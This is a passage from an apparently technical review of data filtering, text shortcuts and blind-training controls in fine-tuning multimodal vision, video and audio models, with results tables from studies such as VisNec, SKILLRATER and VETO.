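AFLite's best-known results come from filtering the test examples as well, and those results are easy to misread. Suppose a test has 600 easy and 400 hard questions, and two models each answer 95% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones correctly. Both get 810 out of 1,000 right, or 81%. If a filter deletes 500 of the easy questions, each model gets 335 of the remaining 500 right, or 67%. Testing the first model on the full set and the second on the filtered set would then show a 14-point gap, even though the models are equally good.

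Real gaps can be larger. RoBERTa scored 88.3% on SNLI after training on 92,000 random examples, but 62.6% on a filtered test set after training on 92,000 AFLite examples. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Since people had not trained on either set, at least part of the model's drop probably comes from harder questions. Le Bras and colleagues reasonably offer the low score as evidence that the filtered benchmark is harder, but it does not show which training set is better.

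Their image experiments show how misleading the scores can be for that purpose. They trained EfficientNet-B7, an image classifier, on 40% of the ImageNet photographs:

| Training photographs | ImageNet validation set (%) | ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|
| random 40% | 78.8 (unfiltered) | 8.5 |
| AFLite 40% | 63.5 (filtered) | 10.4 |

AFLite appears to lower the score by 15 points on the validation sets. On ImageNet-A, a separate collection of difficult photographs that was the same for both models, the AFLite model scores about two points higher. Both models score well below the 20.6% of a model trained on all the training photographs.

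A filtered test can also be unfair to particular models. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used AFLite with 18 different models to filter evaluation data, and stronger models produced harder tests. In smaller experiments with questions people wrote to fool a particular model, that model's score fell disproportionately. A base model will therefore look especially weak on a test made of its own failures, which will make its improvement after fine-tuning look larger.

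### Visual necessity

Dong, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *VisNec*, designed a filter specifically for multimodal training. For each example, they run the model with and without the image and compare how well it predicts the desired answer:

*VisNec score = loss without the image − loss with the image*

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each token of the answer, averaged over the tokens. If a one-token answer has a probability of 5% without the image and 80% with it, the losses are 3.00 and 0.22, and the score is the difference, 2.77 (from unrounded losses). The score is zero if the image has no effect and negative if the image makes the labelled answer less probable. A negative score often points to a labelling error. In one example, an indoor scene is labelled as outdoors.

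Dong and colleagues discard every question with a score of zero or below. They then sort the rest into 20 clusters by meaning and keep the highest-scoring ones in each. Without the clusters, question types that depend heavily on the image, such as geometry, would crowd out others.

They tested this on LLaVA-665K, a general training set, by fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5-7B on 15% of it (98,000 examples). The scores are averages over ten benchmarks, relative to training on everything:

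| How they chose the 15% | Relative score (%) |
|---|---|
| random | 94.2 |
| highest loss without the image | 95.6 |
| loss with the image only | 94.0 |
| VisNec score, no clusters | 97.0 |
| VisNec score, with clusters | 100.2 |

Neither loss helped much by itself, and the clusters contributed about as much as the score did. Dong and colleagues also tested ten other published filters at the same size. The best reached 97.7%, and four did worse than random selection.

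Filtering with VisNec makes it less likely that the learning curve reflects training on questions the model could already answer from the text, but it can't detect a shortcut the model has yet to learn. For example, an image of a room with two chairs makes the answer "2" more probable, so the question gets a high score. A thousand such questions can still teach the model to answer "2" regardless of the image. Blind filtering with the base model has the same limit, as Shin and colleagues note in their video study.

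Like a blind test, the score can't detect questions whose right option is simply the one that best fits the picture. Both losses are computed on the same answer, so the difficulty of producing its format should largely cancel out. Format familiarity therefore remains about as likely an explanation as it is with a random subset.

Testing the trained models without images could settle some of this, but Dong and colleagues don't report doing so. Their results are mixed on POPE, one of the few benchmarks that Madaan and colleagues judged to need both inputs. With LLaVA-665K, VisNec scored 86.0% and random selection 84.9%. With Vision-Flan, a smaller training set, VisNec scored 82.0% and random selection 83.0%, even though VisNec's average over the ten benchmarks was much higher.

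### Fixed thresholds and a schedule

The filters above choose their examples before training starts. A filter can also become stricter along the way. Sahi, Dohmann and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLRATER*, tried this in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, with a model of 2 billion parameters. They train small networks called raters to give high scores to examples that help a model on chosen validation benchmarks. Training has ten stages, and the share of the data that remains in stage *t* is

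*E(t) = 1 − ((t − 1) / 10)²*

The first stage uses everything, the fifth 84% and the last 19%.

With a single rater, this schedule averaged 64.1% over nine benchmarks. The best fixed threshold, which kept the top 90% of the data throughout, averaged 63.7%. The 0.4-point lead is not convincing. Fixed thresholds that kept 90%, 80% and 70% of the data averaged 63.7%, 60.6% and 62.1%, an uneven pattern that suggests noise of a couple of points. The lead also depends entirely on MME, where the schedule scored 76.6% and the 90% threshold 59.4%. Over the other eight benchmarks, the 90% threshold averaged 64.2% and the schedule 62.6%.

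No threshold was best for every task. Keeping 50% of the data gave the highest score on VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs, while keeping 90% was best for reading documents. Some of these differences may be noise, but very strict filtering clearly hurt, with an average score of 51.8% when only the top 10% was kept.

### Why the curves can cross

In Sahi and colleagues' full system, which combines three raters, the filtered model scored lower than the unfiltered model on RealWorldQA after 25,000 training steps (53.5% against 60.6%), but slightly higher after 100,000 steps (61.3% against 60.5%). The filtering schedule kept at least 95.7% of the data throughout the first 25,000 steps, so the two models had trained on nearly the same examples by then. Most of the early 7-point gap must therefore have some other cause, probably chance, and the later reversal may also be due to chance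 rather than a delayed benefit of filtering.

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) reports learning curves that cross for a clearer reason. It studies the pretraining of CLIP models, which encode images and text and learn to match pictures with their captions. From a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs from the web, a popular filter kept the 10% whose captions fit best. When training covered 128 million pairs in total, or about ten passes through the filtered set, filtering raised the average score over 18 tasks by 7.5 points. Beyond about 450 million pairs, training on the unfiltered data gave better results.

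By that point, the model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times and each unfiltered pair only three or four times. The filtered pairs were more useful at first, but a pair teaches less each time it returns. The study models the error *y* after *n* examples as

*y = a·nᵇ + d*

where *a* sets the scale, *d* is the error that no amount of data removes, and *b* is a negative number that is further from zero for more useful data. When an example appears for the (*k* + 1)th time, *b* shrinks to

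*b · (1/2)^(k/τ)*

where τ is a half-life measured in repetitions. With an invented half-life of 10, *b* still has 81% of its original size when an example appears for the fourth time, but only 9% at the 36th. At some point, a fresh example of lower quality teaches the model more than a good one it has seen dozens of times.

How strict the filter should be therefore depends on how long training lasts. At 32 million pairs seen, keeping the top 10% to 20% by caption fit gave the best results and keeping 40% the worst. At 640 million, the order reversed.

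These numbers don't carry over to fine-tuning on a benchmark. CLIP learns by comparing every image in a batch with every caption, so the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the dataset's size, and repeated data may lose its value at a different rate. But a similar effect could occur on a smaller scale. If a filter keeps 1,000 of 10,000 questions and training lasts 940 updates with 32 questions each, the model sees each filtered question about 30 times, compared with three times for each question in the full pool. Training on the filtered questions might therefore give better results than training on the full pool after 100 updates but worse results after 940.

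When the horizontal axis shows the number of distinct examples, the curves for random selection and for a filter that only ranks the questions must meet at the end, because both methods select every question once the subset is as large as the pool. Any advantage of the filter must appear at smaller sizes, and a comparison at a single size can easily miss or overstate it.

### What a fair comparison needs

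Researchers comparing filters should use each one to select the same number of examples, train a model on each selection with the same recipe, and evaluate all the models on the same test. One of the filters should be random selection. The test should not influence any filter, or vice versa. For this reason, Sahi and colleagues kept separate benchmarks for their main evaluation, whereas the DCVLR team knew about LiveXivTQA when it chose Walton.

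An equal budget is harder to define than an equal number of examples, because filtering also uses data and compute. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) points out that claims of efficiency usually ignore the examples used to train the filtering model. *WinoGrande* set aside 6,000 of its 53,000 problems for this purpose. With VisNec, scoring took 12 GPU-hours and fine-tuning on the selected 15% took 11, while fine-tuning on the whole dataset took 76. The same 23 hours would be enough to train on a random 30% or so of the data, which would be a stronger baseline than a random 15%. In the DCVLR study, scoring the whole of Walton to choose 1,000 examples took about 200 GPU-hours. Scores can be reused, so the scoring time matters less to someone who plans many runs.

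Judged by these conditions, the main comparisons look like this:

| Study | Random subset of equal size | Test independent of the filter | Curve for each filter | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shin, Buriek and colleagues | yes | partly | random only | 3 to 5 |
| Dong and colleagues | yes | yes | VisNec only | not reported |
| Yue and colleagues | yes | benchmark not named | no | not reported |
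| Araujo and colleagues | no | yes | no | not reported |
| Le Bras and colleagues, on HANS | yes | yes | no | 5 |
| Sahi and colleagues, main evaluation | no, but unfiltered data for equal steps | yes | yes, over training steps | not reported |

None of these studies plots fine-tuning curves for several filters on one benchmark with repeated runs. The only study with a curve for each filter is about mid-training, and the only one with both clean tests and five runs is about text. None of the multimodal studies reports accuracy with all non-text inputs removed, so even a filter that clearly gives the best results might do so because it leaves more useful shortcuts in the data.

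The missing experiment would need only 60 runs, most of them short, to test four filters at five training-set sizes with three repetitions of each combination.

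## Text shortcuts that appear even after blind filtering

*Blind filtering* removes questions that a model can already answer without the image or video. How well it works depends on how easily a model can learn the remaining text patterns during training. Shin and colleagues applied blind filtering to their questions before fine-tuning video models on Something-Something v2 (SSv2), so their experiment directly tests the method.

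### Building and filtering the questions

*The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense* (2017) describes the first version of the dataset. Crowd workers acted out templates such as "Dropping [something] into [something]" with objects they chose, then typed in the objects' names. The dataset has 174 templates, and Shin and colleagues used 47 of them, in 16 families of two to four. The templates in a family involve the same objects and differ only in what happens over time. The difference can be the direction of a movement, the order of two states (covering or uncovering something), or an outcome, such as whether a pushed object falls off the table.

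Each clip becomes one multiple-choice question. If a worker filmed a cup being pushed to the right, the options would be:

- Pushing a cup from left to right
- Pushing a cup from right to left
- Pulling a cup from right to left
- Pulling a cup from left to right

This wording doesn't obviously favour any option. But eight of the families have only two templates, so the researchers added two options from related templates to reach four. These added options are never the right answer.

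The filter ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B on each question three times without the video, shuffling the options each time, and removed the question if the model was right all three times. A model guessing at random among four options would be right all three times on about one question in 64, so lucky guesses remove few questions.

The filter removed 10.4% of the training questions, leaving 56,922, and 10.7% of the test questions, leaving 8,016. The model's blind accuracy on the remaining test questions was 19.3%. These figures imply that it answered about 28% of the test questions correctly before filtering, only slightly above the 25.7% expected from guessing.

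### Why patterns survive the filter

Removing a question only when the base model answers it correctly in all three queries is a lenient test. If the model gets a question right 80% of the time, it has only a 51% chance of being right all three times, so nearly half of such questions stay in. But a stricter rule that removed any question answered correctly at least once would discard good questions, including 58% of the four-option questions on which the model is purely guessing.

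*From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (2026) shows how severe a strict filter can be on questions about traffic videos. On one dataset, a model not used in the filtering scored 45.45% with the video. Its score fell to 23.54% when the filter removed every question that had been answered correctly without the video. The paper proposes keeping questions where the video changes a model's behaviour, even if its blind answer was right. The same model scored 37.80% on those questions. Some drop is expected because a filter should remove easy questions, but the strict filter also removes questions that a model guessed correctly and would have needed the video to answer reliably.

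Even a perfect blind filter removes only the patterns that the base model already uses. For example, the extra options in SSv2's two-template families are never right, but the base model hasn't learned this, so the filter doesn't remove the pattern. A model can learn it during fine-tuning, from thousands of questions in which these options are wrong. The two-template families supply 3,433 of the 8,016 test questions. A model that learned only to rule out the extra options would get half of those right without the video, which would raise its blind accuracy on the whole test from 25.7% to about 36%.

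Other patterns probably contribute too. Some templates are more common than others in the same family, and the objects' names can help in guessing the answer. In one family, the choice is between something "falling like a rock" and "falling like a feather or paper", so it helps to know that the object is a tissue.

Shin and colleagues don't try to identify the patterns. They argue that people can only filter out patterns they already know about, and that a rule written for one dataset won't carry over to the next. This is fair in general, but the extra options look avoidable. Those options also can't explain all of the shortcuts. Shin and colleagues fine-tuned the model on NExT-QA and STAR, two video datasets without SSv2's templates, again after blind filtering. Blind accuracy rose by 8.1 points on NExT-QA and 11.6 on STAR, while accuracy with the video rose by only 0.8 and 2.6.

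In *SurgCheck* (2026), a model fine-tuned on questions about surgical images identified the surgeon's action with 79.4% accuracy when given the image and 72.6% without it. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers made small changes to the wording, such as replacing the name of an instrument with "tool". A surgical instrument has a limited range of uses, so its name is a strong clue to what the surgeon is doing.

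Blind filtering can still be useful. In *Watch Before You Answer*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini answer 263,071 image and video questions from the text alone and kept the 181,710 it got wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on these with reinforcement learning and tested it on three video benchmarks. With 64 frames per video, it averaged 59.5%, compared with 57.2% before training and 53.3% for a model trained on all the questions.

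The 6.2-point advantage over the unfiltered data probably overstates the filter's benefit. The unfiltered model was Video-R1, an earlier model that also went through supervised fine-tuning, which may have lowered its score. A supervised version of the same base model scored only 55.1%. The comparison also lacks a model trained on a random subset of equal size. The 2.3-point gain over the base model doesn't depend on the comparison with Video-R1, but it doesn't show whether the model learned new shortcuts from the remaining questions.

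### What the models learned on SSv2

Shin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B for up to ten epochs (passes through the training data). Blind accuracy was far above chance after the first epoch, so stopping early wouldn't have avoided the shortcut. Training on only 1,000 questions wouldn't have avoided it either.

The pattern held in all seven models tested, which range from about 2 to 32 billion parameters and use language models from five families. Each gained at least 20 points of blind accuracy. This helps rule out an artefact of the filter. A model tested only on questions it got wrong can improve just by changing its guesses, but several of the other models started close to chance. LLaVA-OneVision-7B began at 24.8% and Gemma4-E2B at 25.7%, so a return to chance can't explain their gains.

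Fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's full-input accuracy from 49.1% to 89.6% and its blind accuracy from 19.3% to 49.8%, so the vision-blind gap widened by 10 points. If we use chance-level accuracy as the base model's blind score instead of 19.3%, the gap starts at 23.4 points and widens by 16.4. By either calculation, the video improves the model's accuracy more after fine-tuning than before.

Shin and colleagues ran a second test that supports this. They left the video in the input but blocked the connections through which the text part of the model reads it. The fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 49.5%, almost exactly its blind accuracy. The video clearly affects the model's answers, but the shortcut still works when the model can't read the video.

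### The shifted tests

*Perception Test* (2023) introduced a benchmark of specially filmed videos with questions about memory, abstraction, physics and semantics. Shin and colleagues applied their blind filter to it as well. Fine-tuning on SSv2 left full-input accuracy at 61.1% but raised blind accuracy from 21.3% to 38.3%, so the gap between them shrank from 39.8 to 22.8 points.

They conclude that the shortcut displaced some of the model's use of the video. The size of the effect is less certain than the raw figures imply, because the questions have three options and guessing gives 33.3%. The base model's blind accuracy was 12 points below chance only because the filter had removed the questions it answered correctly without the video. If fine-tuning had replaced its blind guesses with unrelated ones, blind accuracy would have risen by those 12 points without any useful shortcut. Only the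 remaining 5 points of the increase are above chance. If the blind baseline is set at chance, the gap narrows by 5 points, from 27.8 to 22.8, instead of by 17.

Although average accuracy stayed flat, accuracy rose by 2.1 points on physics questions and 3.5 on memory questions, fell by 3.0 on semantics and hardly changed on abstraction. Memory questions, which had the largest gain, had the smallest rise in blind accuracy.

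On most of the other tests, fine-tuning helped:

| Test set | Full input, before (%) | Full input, after (%) | Full-input change | Blind change | Gap change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Test | 61.1 | 61.1 | 0.0 | +17.0 | −17.0 |
| Vinoground | 55.9 | 63.5 | +7.6 | +13.5 | −5.9 |
| AoTBench | 41.3 | 53.1 | +11.8 | +10.9 | +0.9 |
| MVBench | 58.0 | 56.5 | −1.5 | +7.8 | −9.3 |
| TVBench | 42.4 | 44.3 | +1.9 | +7.6 | −5.7 |
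| TempCompass | 64.0 | 65.8 | +1.8 | +4.0 | −2.2 |

The average gain over the six tests is 3.6 points, compared with 40.5 on SSv2. Most of it comes from Vinoground and AoTBench, which test similar things to SSv2. *Vinoground* (Zhang, Cai and Lee, 2024) paired videos whose captions use the same words in a different order, such as "water turning into ice" and "ice turning into water". *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models* (Xue, Luo and Grauman, 2025) built AoTBench by looking for questions on which models' answers changed most when the video ran backwards. A model trained to tell left from right and opening from closing could plausibly improve on both tests.

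Vinoground also shows that a rise in blind accuracy may not mean a model has learned a shortcut. Every pair of captions appears twice, once with each video, and the right answer changes, so no rule that ignores the video can be expected to beat 50% on the full set. Shin and colleagues' filter kept 665 of the 1,000 questions. If the base model was right on about 500 of the 1,000 and the filter removed 335 of those, the model would get only about 165 of the remaining 665 right, or 25%. A rise of 13.5 points would bring it to about 38%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing. The filter left mostly questions the base model had guessed wrong, so the blind gain probably came from fine-tuning changing some of those guesses rather than from a working shortcut.

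Wrong guesses from the text can lower the base model's accuracy even when it sees the video, so the full-input gains may also be somewhat inflated. AoTBench's questions were selected in this way twice, because Xue and colleagues had already dropped those that Qwen2.5-VL-7B and two other models all answered correctly. On Perception Test, where the filter removed about a quarter of the questions, an unchanged score could hide a small loss on the original benchmark. Scores on the unfiltered tests would settle this.

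The score on MVBench falls by only 1.5 points, with a standard deviation of 0.8 between runs. *MVBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) combines 20 tasks, many of which have little to do with SSv2, such as following navigation instructions or explaining the plot of a TV episode. One task is much closer to SSv2. It asks models to choose between opposite actions, using videos from *Paxion* (2023), which built its data partly from SSv2. MVBench is therefore not a completely independent test, though this overlap should have helped the fine-tuned model.

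MVBench is also a weak test of whether a model follows events over time. *Lost in Time* (Cores, Dorkenwald and colleagues, 2024) reports that shuffling the frames lowered two models' scores on it by only 3.8 and 6.4 points. The paper introduces TVBench, which is designed to depend more on the order of events. A November 2026 update reports 87.35% for Gemini 4 Carbon on TVBench, so the 7-billion-parameter model's small gain there isn't due to a lack of room for improvement.

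The six tests aren't independent either. AoTBench takes questions from several existing benchmarks, including Perception Test, Vinoground, TVBench and TempCompass, and four of MVBench's tasks use Perception Test videos. Gains on two overlapping tests are therefore weaker evidence than gains on two independent ones.

### Keeping training away from the text

Since filtering failed to prevent the shortcut, Shin and colleagues changed the training. Their method, Video-Evidence Training via Orthogonal projection (VETO), constrains the LoRA add-on, BA. The fine-tuned matrix W + BA multiplies an *activation*, a list of numbers that represents part of the input at that point in the model. An activation can be pictured as an arrow, and the arrows produced by text alone mostly point in a small set of directions. VETO prevents any part of an activation that lies in those directions from affecting the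 add-on's output.

1. Run the base model on 400 training questions without their videos, and record the activations that enter each weight matrix. Put them side by side as the columns of a matrix H.
2. Compute C = HHᵀ/n, where n is the number of activations. The eigenvectors of C are the main directions of the activations, and the eigenvalues measure how much of the activations' total squared length lies along each. Keep the leading directions that account for 95% of the total, and make them the columns of a matrix U.
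3. Fine-tune as usual, but after every training step replace A with AP, where

*P = I − UUᵀ*

Multiplying by P deletes whatever lies along the directions in U. For any activation u made up only of those directions, Pu = 0, and therefore

*(W + BAP)u = Wu*

For an activation that is all text, the fine-tuned matrix gives the same output as the base model's matrix. Suppose, in two dimensions, that text lies along the first axis and A is the single row (3, 4). The projection turns A into (0, 4). An activation of (5, 0), which is all text, now gives 0 instead of 15, so the add-on contributes nothing. An activation of (5, 2) gives 8, all of it from the second axis.

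In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the method blocks about 250 of 3,584 directions on average. The model can still learn from the video because including it lowers the share of the text positions' activations in the blocked directions from 95% to 88%, and the add-on can use the remaining 12%.

| Test set | Ordinary fine-tuning, full input (%) | VETO, full input (%) | Ordinary fine-tuning, blind gain | VETO, blind gain |
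|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSv2 | 89.6 | 89.2 | +30.5 | +6.0 |
| Perception Test | 61.1 | 64.3 | +17.0 | +4.9 |
| Vinoground | 63.5 | 66.9 | +13.5 | +7.7 |
| AoTBench | 53.1 | 55.2 | +10.9 | +5.6 |
| MVBench | 56.5 | 58.0 | +7.8 | +3.5 |
| TVBench | 44.3 | 46.4 | +7.6 | +3.0 |
| TempCompass | 65.8 | 67.6 | +4.0 | +2.4 |

VETO loses almost no accuracy on SSv2, and blind accuracy ends at chance (25.3%). VETO beats ordinary fine-tuning on every shifted test, by 1.5 to 3.4 points, but on MVBench this gain only restores the base model's score.

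The low blind scores are less impressive than the full-input ones because VETO holds the model's response to text-only input close to the base model's, and a blind test measures that response. A fairer test keeps the video in the input but prevents the model from reading it. In this test, the VETO model scores 30.2% on SSv2, which is far below the ordinary model's 49.5% but about 5 points above chance, so some of the shortcut remains when the video is present.

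The blind filter can't easily explain VETO's lead on the shifted tests. VETO preserves more of the base model's text-only guesses, and the filter selected questions on which those guesses tend to be wrong, so the filtering should, if anything, put VETO at a disadvantage.

### The alternatives

Shin and colleagues compared VETO with other ways of suppressing the shortcut on SSv2:

| Method | Full-input accuracy (%) | Blind gain (points) |
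|---|---|---|
| ordinary fine-tuning | 89.6 | +30.5 |
| reshuffling the options every epoch | 89.4 | +30.2 |
| Learned-Mixin +H | 83.4 | +13.3 |
| mDPO | 87.0 | +26.1 |
| blocking random directions | 89.6 | +30.4 |
| VETO, only at the start of training | 88.7 | +30.0 |
| VETO, only once after training | 82.4 | +2.4 |
| VETO, after every step | 89.2 | +6.0 |

Reshuffling the answer options made almost no difference, so the shortcut must be in their content rather than in the position of the correct answer.

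Learned-Mixin +H first trains a separate model on the text alone. It then adds that model's predictions to the main model's during training, so the main model gains little from learning the same text shortcuts. This removed more than half of the shortcut but lowered accuracy by 6 points. mDPO trains a model to prefer right answers over wrong ones, and to assign the right answer a lower probability when most of the video is blacked out. It barely reduced the shortcut. Shin and colleagues ran each of these methods once, with settings from earlier papers, so better tuning might narrow the gap between them and VETO. Learned-Mixin +H took about five times as much computing time as ordinary fine-tuning and mDPO about three times, while VETO took 6% more.

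Blocking the same number of random directions had no effect on SSv2, which shows that the choice of directions matters. On Perception Test, random blocking scored 62.1%, compared with 61.1% for ordinary fine-tuning and 64.3% for VETO. Timing also matters, because training drifts back into the blocked directions after a single projection at the start, and a projection at the end removes things the model has come to rely on.

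Blocking more directions seems to work even better on SSv2. Raising the threshold from 95% to 99% lowers the blind gain to 1.1 points, with full-input accuracy at 89.5%. The higher threshold blocks about a quarter of all directions, and Shin and colleagues preferred the smaller set.

### Whether a learned guess does any harm

Shin and colleagues see text shortcuts as harmful only if the pattern no longer holds where people use the model, or if the model's initial guess stops the video from affecting the answer. Otherwise, the model can start from a good guess and use the video to correct it.

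For the first condition, they distinguish the base model's general knowledge from what fine-tuning adds. General knowledge, such as that people usually open doors by the handle, holds outside any dataset, while the frequency of a template in SSv2 is specific to that dataset. They cite the shifted tests as evidence that the guesses added by fine-tuning don't transfer well.

For the second, they measured how confident the models are without the video, using the *entropy* of the probabilities a model gives the options. They expressed it as a share of the maximum, so it is 100% when the options are equally likely and 0% when the model is certain. With four options, a model that gives one of them 70% and the others 10% each has an entropy of 68%. If it gives one option 96%, the entropy is about 15%.

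| Test set | Model | Entropy without video | Entropy with video |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSv2 | ordinary fine-tuning | 16% | 2% |
| SSv2 | VETO | 68% | 2% |
| Perception Test | ordinary fine-tuning | 33% | 14% |
| Perception Test | VETO | 81% | 18% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model is nearly certain of its answers to SSv2 questions without seeing the video, but half of them are wrong. The base model is much less certain without the video, with an entropy of about 75% on SSv2 and 82% on Perception Test, close to VETO's on both.

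Shin and colleagues take this to mean that the fine-tuned model has settled on an answer before processing the video, but the measurement doesn't show that. A model can be confident without the video and still change its answer when given it. This model must often do so on SSv2, where adding the video raises its accuracy by 40 points. VETO's uncertainty without the video mostly confirms that the method did what its formula requires.

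Comparing full-input scores gives better evidence. On SSv2, VETO matches ordinary fine-tuning without using the shortcut, so the shortcut isn't needed for the gain. The shortcut does no visible harm there either, so someone who will only use the model on questions like SSv2's has little reason to worry about it. The two methods also finish within half a point of each other on NExT-QA and STAR. The harm appears only on the shifted tests, where VETO leads by an average of 2.4 points. That lead is consistent enough to take seriously, but it is much smaller than the 17-point rise in blind accuracy on Perception Test.

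The shifted tests all follow fine-tuning on SSv2, whose questions are unusually repetitive, so training on more varied questions might give a different result. All of these results also come from multiple-choice questions. Shin and colleagues say there is no direct way yet to measure the shortcut in free-form answers, where a blind model can't simply pick a letter.

Chen and Li (2026), in *Language Bias in LVLMs*, offer a partial solution. They measure how much training raises the probability of the desired answer when the model sees only the question:

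*text-only gain = log (probability after training / probability before training)*

Chen and Li compute the same quantity with the image included. The gains with and without the image were nearly identical throughout the instruction tuning of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a general training stage on many kinds of questions. They interpret this as strong evidence that the improvement came from the text.

But format learning would produce the same result. Chen and Li note that such models mostly write short descriptive phrases before this stage. Training makes a properly written answer more probable with or without the image, so the two gains would rise together even if the model had learned no shortcut. Multiple-choice scoring can exclude format by comparing only the option letters. The probability of a long answer depends on both its style and its content, and this measure can't separate them.

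Chen and Li also add a small penalty to the training loss whenever the text-only probability moves away from its starting value. With this penalty, LLaVA-1.5-7B improved on most benchmarks, usually by a point or less, though its MMMU score rose from 35.7% to 37.2%. Like VETO, the penalty discourages changes in how the model responds to text alone, but it works through the loss instead of a hard constraint. Shin and colleagues did not include this penalty among the alternatives they tested.

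## Training without the images as a control

*Blind training* is fine-tuning with every image removed or replaced by a blank. If a model trained this way improves as much on real test images as a normally trained copy, the normal copy's improvement is not evidence that it learned from its training images.

### The two-by-two design

The full experiment crosses two choices, whether the model gets the images in training and whether it gets them in the test:

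| | Tested with images | Tested without images |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with images | the usual score after fine-tuning | how much of that score the model can reach from the text |
| Trained without images | how far the model improves without seeing a training image | how much the questions and answers alone can teach |

The difference between the two scores in the top row shows whether the trained model needs images, and the difference between the two in the left column shows whether the training images helped. The bottom right score mostly reflects how much of the benchmark can be answered without images. In *MIRAGE*, for example, a text-only model beat radiologists on questions about chest X-rays. Researchers also need the base model's scores with and without images to calculate the gains from training.

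A common summary, which I'll call the blind share, uses the two gains with real images at test:

*blind share = gain after blind training / gain after normal training*

If normal training adds 20 points and blind training adds 15, blind training reproduces 75% of the gain. The images add the other 5 points in this training run. The normally trained copy may have learned more than that from the images, because it could have learned some things from them that the blind copy learned from the text.

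The share of the gain that training without the images reproduces can also come out too low. In reinforcement learning, a model trained without the images gets fewer answers right, so it has fewer successes to learn from in the same number of steps. Training it for longer might raise its score.

The training runs with and without images have to be the same in every other way, including the questions. Many comparisons between "text-only" and "multimodal" training don't meet this condition.

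### Geometry problems without diagrams

Ye and colleagues used this design with Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B for 100 steps of reinforcement learning on 1,288 problems, rewarding correct answers, and tested it on 601 others. The vision encoder stayed frozen. During training, each question came with its real diagram, a caption, no image, or a uniform grey canvas. The captions came from the same 3B model before training, which described each diagram without seeing the question. The gains below are in points and average three runs:

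| Training | Real diagram at test | Share of normal gain | Grey canvas at test | No image at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (accuracy, %) | 17.5 | | 9.0 | 6.8 |
| real diagrams | +23.8 | 100% | +1.9 | +3.6 |
| captions | +17.1 | 72% | +2.4 | +3.7 |
| no image | +13.7 | 57% | +1.5 | +4.4 |
| grey canvas | +12.5 | 52% | +1.4 | +3.2 |

The diagrams clearly helped, since the weakest run with real diagrams gained 22.3 points and the strongest run without any visual information gained 15.0. But more than half of the normal gain was possible without any training diagrams.

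The share was higher for the 7-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy rose from 23.5% to 48.3% after training with real diagrams and to 42.8% after training with grey canvases, which is 78% of the gain with real diagrams. The 95% interval runs from 64% to 92%, but it doesn't include variation between training runs because there was only one run of each kind.

A text shortcut can't explain much of the gain from training without images, because a shortcut would also work when the diagram is missing at test time. The 3B model trained on grey canvases scored 30.0% when tested with real diagrams but only 10.4% with a grey canvas.

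Answer format explains some of the gain. Before training, the scoring program could extract an answer from the model's reply to 497 of the 601 questions. On those 497, the model gained 20.0 points when trained with real diagrams, 10.7 with no image and 10.1 with a grey canvas, so training without the diagrams produced 54% and 51% of the normal gain. The other 104 questions supplied about 30% of the normal gain on the full test, though they made up only 17% of the questions. Ye and colleagues caution that this split doesn't measure how much of the gain is due to format.

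Much of the remaining gain probably comes from the model getting better at geometry, or from it more often using a method it already had, as happened with random rewards in Shao and colleagues' experiments. Either would help mainly when the model can take lengths and angles from a diagram, which would explain why the gain depends on having diagrams at test time.

Other researchers report much less dependence on images after reinforcement learning. In *Thinking with Deltas*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that removing the images barely lowered accuracy for models trained with one common method, and raised it by 3.5% on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics questions, for models trained with another. These results are hard to reconcile with Ye and colleagues' audit of the untrained 3B model on the same benchmark, in which removing the images lowered accuracy from 72.5% to 51.2% on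 multiple-choice questions and from 50.4% to 11.5% on free-form ones. A model would have to learn many shortcuts in training to make up for that loss.

### The same control in audio and physics

Rouditchenko, Bhati and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-R1*, ran the two-by-two experiment with sound. They trained two audio models with reinforcement learning on AVQA, with and without the recordings, and also on ARC-Easy, a set of text-only science questions. The test was a 1,000-question version of MMAU, which has four options per question:

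| Model | Training | With audio (%) | Without audio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | none | 52.7 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2-Audio | AVQA with audio | 63.2 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2-Audio | AVQA without audio | 58.8 | 42.4 |
| Qwen2-Audio | ARC-Easy | 60.2 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | none | 65.9 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | AVQA with audio | 68.6 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | AVQA without audio | 65.6 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | ARC-Easy | 68.2 | 51.7 |

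For Qwen2-Audio, the blind share on AVQA is 58%, close to the shares on Geometry3K. But the AVQA gains don't depend on having the audio at test time. After normal training, the model gained 10.5 points with the audio and 14.1 without it. Models can therefore learn different things even when their blind shares are similar, so the right column of the design is worth running too.

Rouditchenko and colleagues conclude that training mainly improved the models' reasoning from text. The ARC-Easy results fit this conclusion, since a model can't learn from ordinary science questions which answers are common in questions about sounds, though it could still learn to handle four-option questions. Qwen2.5-Omni's gains are also small enough that chance may account for some of the differences between its rows.

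Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested blind training on physics in *SeePhys Pro*. Their benchmark presents each problem in four forms, starting with text alone and moving more of the information into the image each time, until the image contains the whole problem. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B with either real or black images on about 8,000 physics questions that GPT-5-mini had classified as needing their images.

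| Training | All text (%) | All image (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 9.9 | 6.4 | 3.5 |
| real images | 18.3 | 10.8 | 7.5 |
| black images | 20.9 | 13.0 | 7.9 |

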